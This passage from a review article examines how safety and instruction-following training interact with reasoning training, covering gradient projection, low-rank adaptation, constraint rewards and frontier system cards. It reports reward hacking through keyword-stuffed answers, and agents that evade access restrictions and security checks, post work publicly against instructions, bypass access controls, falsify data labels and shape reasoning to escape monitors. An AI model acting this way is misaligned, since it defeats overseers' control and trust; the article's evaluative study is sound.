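If $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-0.5,1)$, their inner product is −0.5, so the correction adds 0.5 times $g_r$ to $g_s$, which gives $\tilde g_s=(0,1)$. The update still follows the safety gradient in the second direction but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient in the first. If the gradients don't conflict, the formula leaves $g_s$ unchanged.

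The safety reward has four parts. A language model scores whether the reasoning checks the request for harm, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether a refusal offers useful advice. Training also includes mathematics, code and general questions, which provide the training signal for reasoning.

Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax. R1-7B's share of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 46.8% to 1.6%, and its AIME 2024 score stayed at 56.7%. However, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of 10 of 166 problems. That drop could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the claim that the tax is gone.

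Their mathematical guarantee is also limited to the first-order effect of each step on the kinds of reasoning problem used in training. In practice, the projection seems to contribute little. R1-7B trained without it scored 32.5% on LiveCodeBench and 90.6% on MATH-500, compared with 33.7% and 93.1% with it.

These safety results come from a version of R1-7B that refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests, up from 4.7% before safety training. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered this to 22.3% but raised the share of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak to 4.4%. The reasoning scores were measured on the first version, so they don't show how much reasoning ability, if any, the second version lost.

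SAVeR² is one of the few methods tested on a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The model's share of safe answers on a test of reasoning safety rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The published comparison for this model includes no hard mathematics or coding test.

### Changing fewer weights

Instead of changing the examples or the objective, developers can limit which weights the training alters. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the small addition to each frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

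$$W'=W+BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how training can change the matrix, so the model may learn to refuse while disturbing its other skills less. That would explain why Xue and Mirzasoleiman found so little reasoning loss even with DirectRefusal.

Xie and colleagues combined low-rank training with their rewritten DirectRefusal data. The safety average of s1.1-7B rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning average rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. Updating all the weights on the same data had reduced the reasoning average to 48.7%.

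Their comparison with low-rank training on the original data is hard to trust. The low-rank model was no safer than s1.1-7B before safety training, and the two models' scores on five of the eight tests were identical to the last decimal. The adapter may have learned almost nothing, or the researchers may have copied some scores by mistake. We therefore can't tell how much the rewriting adds to low-rank training. They also didn't measure over-refusal for the low-rank model.

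RPSA, another method that Xie and colleagues describe, freezes the individual weights that matter most for reasoning. It finds them with the diagonal of the Fisher information:

$$F_j=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

A high value means that a small change in weight $\theta_j$ would strongly affect the model's predictions on reasoning problems. The diagonal treats each weight separately, so it can miss groups of weights that matter only in combination. If safety and reasoning share neurons, as Yan and colleagues argue, freezing the weights with high values could also make it harder to restore refusals.

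### Recovery and cost compared

The recovery and cost measures from the safety tax experiment require an instruction-tuned model tested in the same way. Only Wang, Tu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues provide one with average scores. A negative cost means that reasoning improved. The other columns show percentages before and after safety training:

| Method | Model | Harmful or unsafe answers | Reasoning | Over-refusal | Recovery | Cost |
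|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (Wang, Tu and colleagues) | R1-7B | 54.6 → 6.7 | AIME: 46.7 → 40.0 | n/a | 136% | 20% |
| Improved data (Zhang, Loye and colleagues) | R1-7B | 63.3 → 6.7 | AIME: 49.2 → 51.7 | 0.8 → 6.7 | n/a | n/a |
| 50 examples mixed in (Yong and Bach) | s1.1-7B | Under 5 after | GPQA, MATH-500: no loss reported | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 61.7 → 3.7 | Four tests: 57.8 → 48.7 | n/a | 130% | 52% |
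| The same with low-rank training (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 61.7 → 1.3 | Four tests: 57.8 → 59.2 | n/a | 136% | −8% |
| Reinforcement learning (Jia and colleagues) | R1-7B | 74 → 34 | AIME: 46.3 → 49.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Self-ReSET (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) | R1-7B | 51.9 → 8.7 | AIME: 51.9 → 52.9 | 8.8 → 3.6 | n/a | n/a |
| SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | R1-7B | 46.8 → 1.6 | AIME: 56.7 → 56.7 | 4.7 → 47.7 | n/a | n/a |
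| SAVeR² with harmless requests (Sun and colleagues) | R1-7B | 46.8 → 4.4 | n/a | 4.7 → 22.3 | n/a | n/a |

These rows can't be used to rank the methods. The Self-ReSET and SAVeR² rows are the closest to a fair comparison on safety, because both use WildJailbreak and start from similar rates. Jia and colleagues' 34% is the share of AIR-Bench requests the model did not refuse, which is a different measure from the others. Zhang, Loye and colleagues used only 50 questions, most of which involved persuasion or automated jailbreaks. The s1.1-7B and R1-7B rows can't be compared on reasoning either, because the tests differ and Xie and colleagues cut responses off at 5,000 tokens. The performance losses for STAR-1 and for the rewritten data also come from different tests. Even before safety training, R1-7B's AIME score ranged from 46.3% to 56.7% between studies, a larger difference than any change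 in AIME score after that training.

Training settings also matter. Four of the studies tested R1-7B after STAR-1 fine-tuning, and its AIME score changed by −6.7, −3.3, −2.9 and +0.6 points. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that STAR-1 lowered the score from 60.0% to 46.0%, while Jia and colleagues found that it rose from 74.2% to 74.7%. A loss of 14 points is too large to be due to chance, so the two groups probably got different results because they trained or tested the model differently. A method's effect on scores in one study is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in another.

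Several methods caused no measured drop in AIME 2024 scores. Average scores rose slightly after safety training with Self-ReSET and with RealSafe data, as did both models' scores in Jia and colleagues' study. The RealSafe result, which covers coding as well as mathematics, shows that supervised fine-tuning can also avoid a measurable loss, though the attack success rate was still 11.5% after training.

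These tests could easily miss a small loss of reasoning ability. Self-ReSET's AIME scores average 16 attempts at each of 30 problems. Even if all 480 answers were independent, the standard error of a before-and-after difference for R1-7B would be about 3 points. Self-ReSET has the best combination of safety, over-refusal and AIME results, but its reasoning tests covered only mathematics, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues also tested graduate-level science and found a gain of 0.4 points in one model and a loss of 1.2 in the other, both small enough to be chance.

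## Restoring instruction following in later training stages

Developers can also repair instruction following with further training after the reasoning stage. DeepSeek, the Qwen team and the Allen Institute for AI published scores for intermediate versions of their models, which show what each stage changed. Let $I$ be the instruction-following score and $M$ the score on a hard mathematics test. The mathematics points lost for each instruction-following point gained are

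$$\text{cost per point}=\frac{M_{\text{before}}-M_{\text{after}}}{I_{\text{after}}-I_{\text{before}}}$$

If $M$ falls from 80 to 78 while $I$ rises from 70 to 80, $M$ loses 0.2 points for each point gained in $I$. A negative ratio means that both scores improved.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 by stage

DeepSeek built R1 in four steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores after each:

- **Dev1:** supervised fine-tuning of the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning.
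- **Dev2:** reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
- **Dev3:** supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
- **R1:** reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general prompts.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has a similar table for Qwen3-32B. Stages 1 and 2 were trace imitation and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In Stage 3, the team fine-tuned the model on reasoning responses it had written itself, along with direct answers to a wide range of requests. Stage 4 was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following. The Qwen3 scores are with thinking on:

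| Step | IFEval | AIME 2024 | AIME points lost per IFEval point |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero → Dev1 | 46.6 → 71.7 | 77.9 → 59.0 | 0.75 |
| Dev1 → Dev2 | 71.7 → 72.0 | 59.0 → 74.0 | n/a (IFEval almost unchanged) |
| Dev2 → Dev3 | 72.0 → 78.1 | 74.0 → 78.1 | −0.67 |
| Dev3 → R1 | 78.1 → 83.3 | 78.1 → 79.8 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B, Stage 2 → 3 | 73.0 → 78.4 | 83.8 → 81.9 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, Stage 3 → 4 | 78.4 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 81.4 | 0.08 |

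DeepSeek trained Dev1 from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so the 0.75 in the first row does not measure a real trade-off. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that Dev3 also started from the base model, so the third row has the same problem. Only Dev2 and R1 continued from the preceding model, and AIME scores rose in both steps.

The finished R1 scored 36.7 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval and 1.9 points higher on the AIME mathematics test. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, the score fell from 88.1 to 78.8, a loss of 0.25 points for each point gained on IFEval. The evidence that R1 lost mathematical ability compared with R1-Zero is therefore mixed.

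Qwen3-32B suits this calculation better because each training stage started from the previous stage's model. Over both stages, it gained 12.0 points on IFEval and lost 2.4 on AIME, or 0.20 AIME points lost per IFEval point gained. The team sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems. Assuming those answers are independent, the loss is about two standard errors. Scores on LiveCodeBench also fell, from 68.4 to 65.7. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities, and says it accepted this trade-off.

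Stage 4 lowered the AIME score less than Stage 3 did for each point gained in instruction following. This would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the AIME losses of 1.9 and 0.5 points are too close to confirm it.

"Restoring" describes these results only loosely, because neither R1 nor Qwen3-32B was a chat model before its reasoning training. The later stages may have taught much of their instruction following for the first time.

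The finished Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher on IFEval with thinking (85.0) than without (83.2). The four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters also scored 0.7 to 4.7 points higher with thinking in the team's tests. Senthil Kumar found that Qwen3 models scored slightly lower with thinking, so whether thinking raises or lowers the score may depend on settings such as how answers are sampled.

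Smaller models can learn the recovered skill by imitating larger ones. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B on responses from larger Qwen3 models, then trained it to match a larger model's token probabilities on its own responses. It scored 85.0 on IFEval, as high as Qwen3-32B, whereas the larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.5 in the same report. A model trained by imitation can therefore follow instructions well, although training on its own responses in the second step may also have helped.

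### Olmo 3, with safety scores

For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report scores after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after the final reinforcement learning. Higher is better in every row:

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
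| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Safety average | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Preference tuning raised mathematics scores by about 5 points and lowered IFEval by 2. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval by 12.3 points, while AIME 2024 fell by about 3 points and AIME 2025 rose by about 2, an average loss of about half a point across the two competitions. The loss may have been this small because the developers kept mathematics and code in the reinforcement learning alongside general tasks.

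The developers' own safety average rose at every stage, but an outside test by Latif and colleagues found that preference tuning made unsafe answers more common. From supervised fine-tuning to the final model, the unsafe rate fell by 1.3 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 1.5 points on AILuminate. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the large gain in instruction following came with no clear change in refusals.

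They also tested Olmo 3 models that the Allen Institute had trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each on a different kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts. The rate was 35.1% after training on mathematics, 25.7% after code, 10.3% after instruction following and 55.7% after general tasks. The low rate for instruction following is surprising if the reward only checked constraints. The model may have learned to refuse, or it may have written text that met the constraints but gave little useful help. Testing it on harmless requests would show which explanation is right.

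### Turning a word limit into a reward

Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints uses the RLVR objective with a different verifier. For the instruction "answer in under 100 words", the verifier is a program that removes the chain of thought, splits the answer at the spaces and counts the pieces. It returns 1 if there are fewer than 100 and 0 otherwise. It does not check the content, so an empty answer also earns the reward.

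When a prompt has a correct answer as well as a constraint, the developer has to combine two rewards. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and $k$ be 1 for a kept constraint. Two simple choices are the sum $c+k$ and the product $c\times k$. These are the GRPO advantages they would give the four answers from the first example, where the user asked for at most 50 words:

| Answer | Correct? | Within 50 words? | Correctness only | Sum | Product |
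|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | +1 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Yes | No | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | No | Yes | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | No | No | −1 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

The sum and the product both give a short correct answer a higher reward than a long correct one, which the original reward did not. With the sum, a wrong answer of the right length gets the same reward as a correct one that is too long. Giving the length constraint half the weight would give the correct answer the higher reward. The product rewards only answers that are both correct and the right length, so the model learns nothing from a group in which no answer is both.

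Developers can avoid this choice by using a different reward for each kind of prompt. The Tülu 3 team rewarded the model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for following constraints in other prompts. This training never requires the model to solve a mathematics problem while following constraints, which MathIF tests.

### Constraint types absent from training

Does a model trained like this learn to follow instructions, or only the constraints it has practised? Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to find out. Its 300 prompts use 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. For training, they used the 25 types from IFEval and 29 further new types, none of which appear in IFBench. Each training prompt carried several constraints, and the reward was a weighted sum over them:

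$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,m_i\,v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the program's verdict on the $i$-th constraint, and $w_i$ and $m_i$ are a weight and a multiplier. They applied GRPO with this reward to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its preference tuning. The table includes a second version, whose reward also came from a preference model, and AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the general quality of answers:

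| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Constraint reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Constraint and preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | n/a |

Training with the constraint reward alone raised the score on unseen constraint types by 19 points, or about five standard errors, so the skill generalises. The gain was uneven, though. The score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on IFBench's constraints about words, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on those about counting. The trained model still broke constraints on more than half of the prompts.

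Variety in the training data helped. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on fewer, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three. Models also did consistently better when the range of numbers in their training constraints included the test range than when the two ranges were separate, for example with limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test.

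Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with preference tuning, using the same prompts and the same starting Tülu 3 model. GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and preference tuning scored 79.67. On IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this comparison, reinforcement learning was therefore clearly better only on familiar constraints.

Tülu 3 is a chat model, but Pyatkin and colleagues ran a related experiment with models that reason. They trained three base models with a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, and these models scored 46.6 to 54.1 on IFBench. Three instruction-tuned models scored 44.6 to 45.9 after training. The researchers conclude that reasoning improves generalisation, but the two groups also started from different checkpoints. The result still suggests that a chain of thought need not hurt compliance when the reward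 depends on satisfying the constraints.

*VerIF* (2025) reports similar generalisation from less varied training. Reinforcement learning on only five types of constraint (length, keywords, format, content and style) improved results on most types in IFEval, including some the model had not practised. A program checked some constraints and QwQ-32B judged the rest. The model trained with both scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the program and 74.7 without QwQ-32B. A language-model judge can assess constraints that a short program can't, such as style, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's errors.

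### Answers that satisfy only the checker

The constraint reward made Tülu 3 a worse assistant in other respects, lowering its AlpacaEval score by 12 points. In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the model had to work out what price would maximise a flower shop's profit, in a response with at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The model wrote the five words in bold over and over and never attempted the problem.

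This is reward hacking, and it happens because no term in the formula for $V$ depends on the answer to the question. To measure the effect more generally, the researchers removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the answers addressed the remaining request. It rated the original model's answers higher than the trained model's.

Their remedy adds a score $S$ from a preference model. With a threshold of 7, close to the average score, the final reward is

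$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, a word limit, worth 1 point. A good answer that keeps to the limit scores 2, a string of keywords that keeps to it scores 0.5, and a good answer that breaks it scores 0. The string of keywords still scores higher than the good answer that breaks the limit, but it no longer gets the maximum score.

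The added score restored most of the AlpacaEval result but cut the IFBench gain over the starting model from 19 points to 4.5, and a gain that small could be chance. Pyatkin and colleagues call the loss in instruction following slight, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 44.6 to 30. They report these scores after 1,100 training steps, while a typical run had about 2,000, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

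### Magistral

The results for the French company Mistral's first reasoning model suggest that a repair isn't always necessary. *Magistral* (2025) describes how Mistral trained Magistral Medium from an instruction-tuned model, Mistral Medium 3, with reinforcement learning alone:

| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 |
| IFEval (Mistral's corrected version) | 86.8 | 87.4 |
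| Calling software functions (internal test) | 87.2 | 87.4 |

The baseline is matched, and the gain in mathematics is far larger than in the RLVR models that Cho and colleagues tested. If Mistral's version of IFEval has about as many prompts as the public one, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. The result therefore rules out a drop like the 23 points in s1-32B, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points. The result doesn't cover refusals, so it doesn't show whether a long run of reinforcement learning weakens them.

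In DeepSeek's step from Dev1 to Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score by 15 points and left the IFEval score almost unchanged.

Mistral's method differed in several ways from those that produced large losses. It used no reasoning traces from another model. It also started from a model that already followed instructions well, unlike the base models in Fu and colleagues' experiment. The training problems covered only mathematics and code, but the reward included two checkable instructions. Let $f$, $c$ and $\ell$ be 1 if the response had the required format, was correct, and used the same language throughout as the problem. Apart from a small penalty for responses close to the length limit, the reward was

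$$R=f\,(0.1+0.9\,c+0.1\,\ell)$$

A response in the wrong format received no reward, even if it was correct. The system prompt stated both rules, and Mistral translated a tenth of the English problems into six other languages, so the model kept getting practice at following written instructions. This may have preserved its instruction following more generally. A format reward also seemed to help one model in Fu and colleagues' experiment, but Mistral doesn't report IFEval results for a version trained without these rewards.

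A KL penalty can't explain why Magistral Medium kept its instruction-following score, because Mistral removed the penalty. Mistral's researchers write that models trained with GRPO move far from their starting point with or without it. If Magistral Medium also moved far, it did so without losing its instruction-following score.

Mistral also trained three versions of a 24-billion-parameter model that would allow a direct comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. One was trained on Magistral Medium's reasoning traces, one with reinforcement learning alone, and one with both. To preserve other abilities, Mistral included 10% general instruction examples in the imitation data. The published comparison of the three versions contains only reasoning benchmarks. IFEval scores would show whether the 10% was enough to preserve instruction following.

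## Evidence from frontier models

Mistral published Magistral Medium's scores next to those of the chat model it started from. No such comparison is public for the strongest systems of 2026. Their developers publish system cards, safety reports that accompany a release and compare each new model with its predecessor. The predecessor is usually a reasoning model too, so these comparisons can show whether a series of models is getting safer but not the effect of reasoning training.

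### Refusals and over-refusal

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety results were broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. It responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, and it rarely refused harmless requests. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

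These differences are small compared with the rise of more than 40 points in harmful answers from s1.1-32B, but that model had no later safety training. A stable refusal rate in Opus 5.5 could mean either that reasoning training does no harm or that Anthropic's safety training repairs the harm it does.

The results were less reassuring when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent. Anthropic tested it on coding and computer-use tasks without the extra safeguards used in the finished product. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's security-related coding tests, but it also refused more harmless ones. Both results look like shifts in how readily the model helps.

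Over-refusal of ordinary requests seems to have become rare. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, relays a rate of 0.04% for that model on harmless requests with detailed context. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model and responds harmlessly and consistently to single harmful requests. In some conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour, however, Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed answers than Anthropic wanted. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's app made it handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt.

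OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at responding safely to harmful requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The main test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), uses difficult conversations based on real use and runs without the product's filters. The score is the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies. Astra matched or outperformed Sol across the safety evaluations.

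OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours a new model. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe, and each fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, but mostly different ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would fail 100% of the time and the new one about 1%. The real bias is probably much smaller, because OpenAI drew on several models and the same model can answer differently on a second attempt. Still, the test is better at showing whether OpenAI fixed known problems than at measuring overall progress.

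Scores in different system cards are also hard to compare. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the same kind of benchmark but described a measure that checked only the model's output. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards, and it tested Sol again for the Astra card.

OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacking model that had not produced any of Astra's training data. Astra refused at high rates on these tests, which is some evidence that its refusals generalise, although the prompts were again designed to defeat earlier models.

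### User constraints, control of reasoning and overthinking

Little data exists on how well frontier models follow the kinds of constraints that IFEval and MathIF test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains benchmark tables for nine areas, from coding to abstract reasoning, but no score for keeping to a word limit or a required format. The system card reports a related test, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. This test measures whether a model gives priority to the developer's instructions, and a model could do well on it while miscounting words.

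Astra is also better at finding information in very long texts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8% on a retrieval test with between 512,000 and a million tokens. Better retrieval should help if the distance hypothesis of Fu and colleagues is right, but it would not close the execution gap that Senthil Kumar described. OpenAI also writes that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. It says Astra handles such messages better, but gives no score for this.

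One kind of instruction following did improve during reinforcement learning. The open models that Kwon and colleagues tested rarely followed instructions about their own reasoning, but OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought much better than Sol, and that this ability grew during reinforcement learning in a way it had not seen in previous models. OpenAI considers the ability a problem because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also hide misbehaviour from the people and programs that monitor it. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular content in the reasoning to any significant degree, and is still looking for the cause.

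Frontier models still overthink in some form. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, relays Anthropic's explanation of why Opus 5 was weaker than a larger Claude model in biology, and mentions that it checked its own work unproductively and tended to over-engineer. For Opus 4.6, thezvi notes that a higher effort setting can improve answers but often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Neither account gives rates, so we can't tell whether overthinking is more or less common in these models than in the open ones.

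The most useful independent test would run one frontier model with thinking on and off and compare its refusals and its compliance with constraints. The closest test so far is the 2025 one by Li and colleagues, in which reasoning before answering made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's IFEval score. Researchers outside OpenAI can't run the full test on Astra because OpenAI hasn't released its version that answers without any reasoning, and has no current plans to.

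### Authorised scope

A refusal test checks whether the model correctly decides to help with a request or refuse it. A model working as an agent can do something nobody allowed, such as spending money, reading private files or publishing results, even when the request is harmless. Staying within authorised scope means doing the task using only the access and actions that the user or operator has permitted. Some limits are explicit, while others are implied, for example by a login page.

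Suppose an agent takes actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and let $S$ be the set of actions it has permission to take. It stays within scope if

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}(a_t\in S)=1$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other. This has the same form as hard accuracy in MathIF, so a single violation is enough to fail. If each action independently has a probability $p$ of going out of scope, the chance of at least one violation is $1-(1-p)^T$. With $p=0.001$, that is about 1% for 10 actions and 63% for 1,000. A model can therefore break the rules far more often on long tasks without becoming any more careless per action. Short prompts with a single answer can't reveal this.

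### The GitHub incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes staff's use of an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way around restrictions meant to block outside access, then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

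In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both openly described what it was doing.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It concluded that its existing tests had missed these failures and that judging one action at a time was not enough, because a sequence could look unacceptable as a whole even if each step looked acceptable. It built new tests from the incidents and a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following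 weeks.

OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. This is the closest frontier parallel to the missed constraints in MathIF, and as with the open models, training the missing skill directly helped. But forgetting can't explain the whole episode, because a model that had only forgotten the Slack instruction would still have run into the restrictions on outside access, and this model worked around them.

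### Scope tests of GPT-6 Astra

For Astra, OpenAI built several tests in which an agent meets an obstacle or a temptation. Some start right after the obstacle. In one of these, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe, and the agent fails if it retries something similar or evades the block. In another, the environment itself has denied access. The "honeypot" test gives the agent an extremely hard security exercise and plants an easier target outside the assigned one. The office tasks involve ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. These are the failure rates:

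| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | Retrying or evading the block | 5% | 0% |
| Access warning | Working around the warning | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions from other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Office and browser tasks | Unauthorised or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
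| The same, with a policy on when to ask | Unauthorised or harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Both models took the same tests, and OpenAI constructed the first two after Astra's training had finished, so the improvement on those two is unlikely to come from practice on them. The honeypot result needs more caution because OpenAI designed this test after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during similar security exercises, and because Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The test also has only two planted targets. OpenAI reports 48.2% for Sol on the same test in the launch announcement, so even a headline figure can vary by several points between OpenAI's documents.

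A rate of 0% doesn't establish that the behaviour is gone. If a model never fails in $n$ independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level, or 1% for 300 runs. At that rate, an agent that handles many thousands of tasks would fail many times. Astra also still worked around almost one warning in five.

The last two rows show how much written instructions can help. Adding the policy, which specifies when the agent should get the user's approval, cut Sol's failure rate by more than half. Astra's failure rate improved little, and its rate of leaking data stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

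OpenAI also ran a computer-use safety test on Anthropic's models. The rate of misaligned outcomes was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, and because it designed the test, the test may suit Astra's training better than that of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) likewise describes its newest model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries. Anthropic bases its alignment assessment partly on thousands of simulated scenarios, and has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

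To estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had Astra and Sol each write a new final turn with simulated tools, and used an automatic monitor to grade any misbehaviour. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference of almost four standard errors if the flags are independent. However, it flagged Astra more often for searching for login credentials. In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal route rejected the change, Astra made it without asking, by bypassing the application's access controls.

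### Outside tests

Tests by outside organisations gave more mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's card reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An explicit rule therefore prevented nearly all of the violations, and the remaining weakness is mostly in respecting limits that the instructions don't state.

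In a subset of runs more likely to provoke such behaviour, Astra considered the permitted scope in its reasoning every time but often exceeded it anyway. This resembles the behaviour of the open models that recognised a request as harmful and then complied. The resemblance may be superficial, because Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems. AISI had not settled this question when OpenAI published the card.

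AISI also found that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. OpenAI's card gives no AISI results for Sol, so these tests don't show whether Astra stays within scope better than its predecessor.

Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, found an improvement. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. At the highest effort setting, however, Astra's reasoning included remarks that it might be in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore considers the low rates weak evidence in either direction. In the Codex replay, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. The difference in serious flags remained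 after excluding cases where either model made such a remark. This is mildly reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

### What would identify the cause

No one has published scores for a frontier model from just before and just after its reasoning training, so it is unclear whether these incidents have the same cause as the losses in small reasoning models. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Training that rewards finished work could produce both habits, as it did when Shen rewarded a small agent only for completing the task.

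The new models also work for hours instead of minutes and have more tools than older ones, so they have more chances to go out of scope. They are also more capable, so the earlier models that gave up on posting to GitHub may have done so because they were less able to find a way out, not because they were more obedient.

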